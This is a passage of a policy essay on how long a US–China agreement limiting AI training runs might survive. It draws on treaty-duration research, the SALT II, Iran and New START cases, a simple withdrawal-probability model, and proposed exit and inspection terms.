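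| Political statement | Nobody | Any president, without notice | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |

The first three are equally binding under international law. Even a treaty does not reliably stop a president from withdrawing. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to overrule him. Congress has tried to prevent this in one case, with a 2023 law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI agreement.

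A domestic law can also outlast the international agreement. If Congress made it illegal to train models above a certain size, a president who left the agreement would still have to enforce that law until Congress repealed it. Hawks would object that the law could bind American companies while Chinese companies were free to train larger models. Congress could address this by making the law lapse if China left the agreement or refused inspections.

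In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012. He estimated that a typical treaty had a 15 per cent chance of ending within the period he observed, compared with 50 per cent for a typical executive agreement. The gap remained after he allowed for subject, partner country, president and the party balance in the Senate. His executive agreements include those that Congress had authorised, which earlier studies estimated to be the great majority.

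A president can usually end a treaty alone, so the Senate vote probably does more than the legal form to make a treaty last. A president almost always needs the other party's help to get 67 senators, and senators who voted for a treaty have a reason to defend it later. Nyarko found some support for a related explanation, that presidents go through a difficult vote only for promises they mean to keep. His estimates imply that a treaty's risk of ending at any moment was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's when the president had weak support in the Senate, and about 31 per cent when support was stronger. The difference between the two figures is small, and he calls this evidence preliminary.

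Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements end because the parties planned it. Executive agreements more often deal with unpredictable subjects, such as crop sales, and more often have a fixed term. Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided exports between producing countries. Brazil wanted to keep its large share, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the division would expire. Cooperation continued through a series of short agreements, under which Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983.

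AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee market. China might accept a smaller share of computing power for five years, though it would never accept one permanently. If the two governments then renewed the limit three times, for five years each time and with different shares, they would have cooperated for 20 years. Anyone who judged agreements by whether their original text survived would count three failures.

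### SALT II and the Iran deal

The limits in SALT II outlasted the treaty's failure in the Senate. Carter's withdrawal of the treaty in 1980 is the standard warning about the two-thirds rule. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification*, a collection of case studies, places it beside the Treaty of Versailles as a case in which years of diplomacy failed to win the Senate's consent. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but his administration largely observed its limits as long as the Soviet Union did the same. He abandoned them only in 1986, after the treaty would have expired.

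An unratified treaty survived a change of party and a hawkish president for more than five years. Each superpower could build more missiles if the other did, so staying within the limits suited both. A limit on AI training might survive in the same way if Washington and Beijing could each see what the other was doing and neither expected to win the race that would follow if the limit ended.

Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty. Under a law passed that year, Congress could block the deal only by passing a resolution of disapproval over his veto, so he needed 34 senators to protect it instead of 67 to approve it. Senate Democrats kept the resolution from reaching a final vote. Myrick recounts that many White House officials had at first expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement. But as the 2016 Republican primary approached, Republican legislators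 gained more from attacking it. Senator Tom Cotton published an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse it.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. His party had opposed the deal from the start, and good verification was not enough to save it. Iran began to exceed the limits only in 2019, so in this case the autocracy kept its promise for longer than the democracy did.

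Myrick also points out that, in theory, Republican hostility should have helped Obama negotiate, as a firm legislature helps Schelling's negotiator. But Cotton's letter gave Iran reason to fear that Republicans would cancel even a good deal.

New START, Obama's other large arms agreement, shows how a Senate vote can help a deal last. To win ratification, Obama had to make costly promises to senators, known as the ratification premium, and he delayed the vote until after the 2010 midterms. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that this timing gave a few moderate Republicans enough cover to support the treaty. It lasted through Trump's first term, and Joe Biden extended it two weeks after taking office, just before it was due to expire. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended in 2026. By comparison,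 the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the vote. Russia could have rebuilt its arsenal quickly if Trump had left New START, whereas Iran had no nuclear weapons and Trump thought sanctions would force it to accept better terms. Even so, an agreement that avoids a hostile vote also gives the opposition no stake in it. The AI incident channel, the dialogue and the Shenzhen understanding all have this weakness, though they require so little that the next president may not bother to cancel them.

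### Which treaties Washington leaves

Between 1963 and 2021 the United States made 24 major decisions on whether to join, extend, reject or leave arms control treaties. It supported the treaty in 15 of them. Eight of the other nine decisions came after the Cold War; the exception was the failure of SALT II.

Democratic presidents had trouble getting a treaty ratified when it seemed to bind the United States more tightly than its rivals. The Senate rejected Bill Clinton's nuclear test ban in 1999, and one Republican argued that adversaries could keep testing underground while the United States complied. The treaties that Democrats did get ratified all imposed comparable duties on the other major powers. If the United States led in AI, its president would find it hard to show that the duties were comparable, because the same limit on training would require the leader and the follower to give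 up different things.

Republican presidents made all three decisions to leave treaties already in force, and Republican presidents had also signed all three. Richard Nixon signed the treaty limiting missile defences, which George W. Bush left in 2002. Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed by Reagan, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights and was signed by George H. W. Bush. A hawk's signature can help a treaty through the Senate, but it apparently does not stop later hawks from leaving it.

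Legislators did not stop Trump either. Böller, a political scientist, found that Republicans in Congress resisted him on foreign aid but supported him on arms control, where he was continuing what the party already wanted. A future Republican president would probably get similar support for leaving an AI agreement if the party saw it as arms control, and less if the party saw it as a restraint on China or on unpopular technology companies.

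How a president treats arms agreements does not depend only on party. George W. Bush left the missile defence treaty and signed the Moscow Treaty with Russia within about six months. Obama's and Trump's officials agreed that Russia was violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Obama stayed in and pressed Russia to comply, while Trump left. A Chinese violation of an AI limit might likewise end the agreement under one president and lead to a long dispute under another.

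### Surviving three elections

A simple calculation shows how much cross-party support could matter. Let c be the chance that a presidential election changes the ruling party, and q the chance that the new party quits the agreement. Let r be the yearly chance that China leaves. The chance that an agreement survives n elections over T years is then:

(1 − cq)^n × (1 − r)^T

Suppose that half of elections change the ruling party and that the new party quits the agreement 40 per cent of the time. Each election then carries a 20 per cent risk of withdrawal, and the agreement has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 cubed) of surviving three elections. If support from both parties cuts the new party's chance of quitting to 10 per cent, the risk per election falls to 5 per cent and the chance of surviving three elections rises to about 86 per cent.

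If China had a 1.5 per cent chance of leaving in any year, it would have about an 83 per cent chance of staying for 12 years. Multiplying the two countries' chances of staying gives an agreement about a 43 per cent chance of lasting 12 years if only one American party supports it, and about 72 per cent if both do. All these inputs are invented. The multiplication also assumes that the two risks are independent, but a crisis over Taiwan could make both countries leave at once.

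The constant yearly risk of 1.5 per cent for China is probably the least realistic figure, because the risk is likely to be concentrated around a change of leader. If Xi left office during the 12 years and his successor had a 30 per cent chance of abandoning the agreement, on top of the yearly risk, the agreement's chance of surviving would fall to about 30 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. In the second case, China would be more likely than the United States to abandon the agreement, even though only the United States holds competitive elections.

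Suppose a president can choose between an executive agreement that is certain to take effect but has one-party support, and a treaty that would have support from both parties but might fail in the Senate and leave nothing. On the same figures, the treaty offers a better chance of a limit still being in force after 12 years only if the Senate is at least 60 per cent likely to approve it, since 0.51 divided by 0.86 is about 0.6. A president who thinks the next few years are the most dangerous might reasonably prefer the executive agreement even if Senate approval is more likely than that.

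A shorter term also helps. A five-year agreement signed in mid-2027 would face only the 2028 election. Even with one-party support, it would have about a 74 per cent chance of lasting its full term.

### When the technology changes faster than the text

A missile that a treaty counted in 1991 was much the same missile ten years later, but AI developers can within months change what a given amount of computing produces. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. On that trend, after roughly 18 months, a legal training run at their ceiling of 10^24 operations could match gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times as much computing. By the first review conference, three years in, the ceiling would allow capabilities that had originally required 27 times as much.

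An agreement could therefore remain in force but gradually stop limiting anything. This is one reason the draft bans research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that a single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. Another jump of that size could make the ceiling ineffective with little warning.

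Under the draft, a technical body could tighten the thresholds, subject to a veto by an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. This would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, but each change could reopen the domestic dispute over the agreement. A senator who had voted for one ceiling might complain that officials had since agreed to a lower one with Beijing. A president who wanted to avoid that complaint could veto the change, even if the agreement no longer worked without it.

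Sudden progress also changes who wants to leave the agreement. If an American company found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, investors and generals might press the president to use the advantage before China discovered the same method. China would face the same temptation if its laboratories found the method first. Either country could react this way without an election, although a campaign would give the American opposition a chance to promise to leave.

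### Two ways out of an AI limit

Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified what conditions would fulfill its purpose and allow the whole agreement to end. Most only include terms for a dissatisfied member to leave. He proposes a limit with a planned end, while Scher and colleagues propose one that continues until governments consider advanced AI safe. The table compares their exit terms.

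| Term | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, after which the parties adopt conditions for relaxing the limit, extend it by two years or end it | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that endanger the country's supreme interests |
| Notice | Four months | Twelve months |
| Duties of a country that leaves | None specified | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |
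| Position after leaving | Free of the limit | Still open to sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military action if it pursues superintelligence |

Finke bases the four months on construction times. If a country outside the agreement started building a data centre large enough to compete, the members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest such project so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, he would prefer no withdrawal clause. He also wants a new organisation to spend the five years working out when it would be safe to relax the limit, since nobody can yet define this.

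Neither notice period would delay a determined president for long. A president who gave notice on taking office on 20 January would be free of Finke's agreement on 20 May and of the other by the following January. The requirement to cite extraordinary events would also do little to prevent withdrawal, because the departing country decides whether such events have occurred. Bush left the missile defence treaty under a clause of this kind, citing the threat from terrorists and hostile states.

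The two differ more in what happens when nobody acts. Finke's limit lapses unless the parties agree on something new, while one with no end date continues until a party leaves. A five-year agreement signed in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2032, in the middle of a presidential campaign. A president who feared looking weak could let it lapse and deny having broken any promise. Finke acknowledges another danger, that developers who expect an agreement to expire will use its last months to prepare for a race.

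The clause requiring a country that leaves to surrender its chips is meant to discourage leaving, but it may be impossible to enforce against a major power. A president who left to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to hand over the computers needed for it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chip clusters. After the dispute over the H20, Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome an American switch in their data centres, and American generals would probably object to a Chinese one in theirs.

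### Which terms would look weak

Equal ceilings are the easiest term to defend at home, because voters can see that both countries accept the same number. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, and Congress responded by demanding that future agreements not set lower limits for the United States. An AI agreement that gave China room to catch up would invite the same response, even if it were the only kind China would sign.

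Inspections would let a president rebut the charge of simply trusting China. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The United States and China would also receive all the technical body's information and continue their own intelligence work. Auditors from both countries could work inside selected organisations, and members would offer asylum to people who reported violations.

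But the draft allows these challenge inspections only if the executive council agrees by consensus. As long as its members are the United States and China, China could block an inspection of a Chinese site. American opponents of the agreement could easily explain this to voters. Removing the veto would address that criticism, but China could then demand entry to an American military laboratory, which many of the same opponents would resist.

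The exit terms are even more open to political attack. A country that left would have to disable its chips or place them under control approved by a council that includes its rival. Members would also agree not to treat a justified attack on their AI facilities as a provocation. Both rules would apply equally to China, so a president could call the agreement tough. Still, it is hard to imagine 67 senators voting for a text under which China might lawfully sabotage an American data centre.

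It would be much easier to win support for Finke's short notice period and five-year term, because a president could tell sceptics that the United States was free to leave if China cheated or another country caught up. But those terms would also let the next president leave almost as easily for no good reason. How long the agreement was likely to last would then depend mainly on whether the other American party had come to support it.

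Negotiators could let a country leave at once if its rival refused an inspection, but require it to wait a year and obtain its own legislature's consent if it left for any other reason. The president could then deny that the agreement trapped the United States with a cheat, while a successor who merely disliked the agreement would have to win a vote to leave. A president who wanted to leave could abuse the clause by demanding an inspection that China was certain to refuse.
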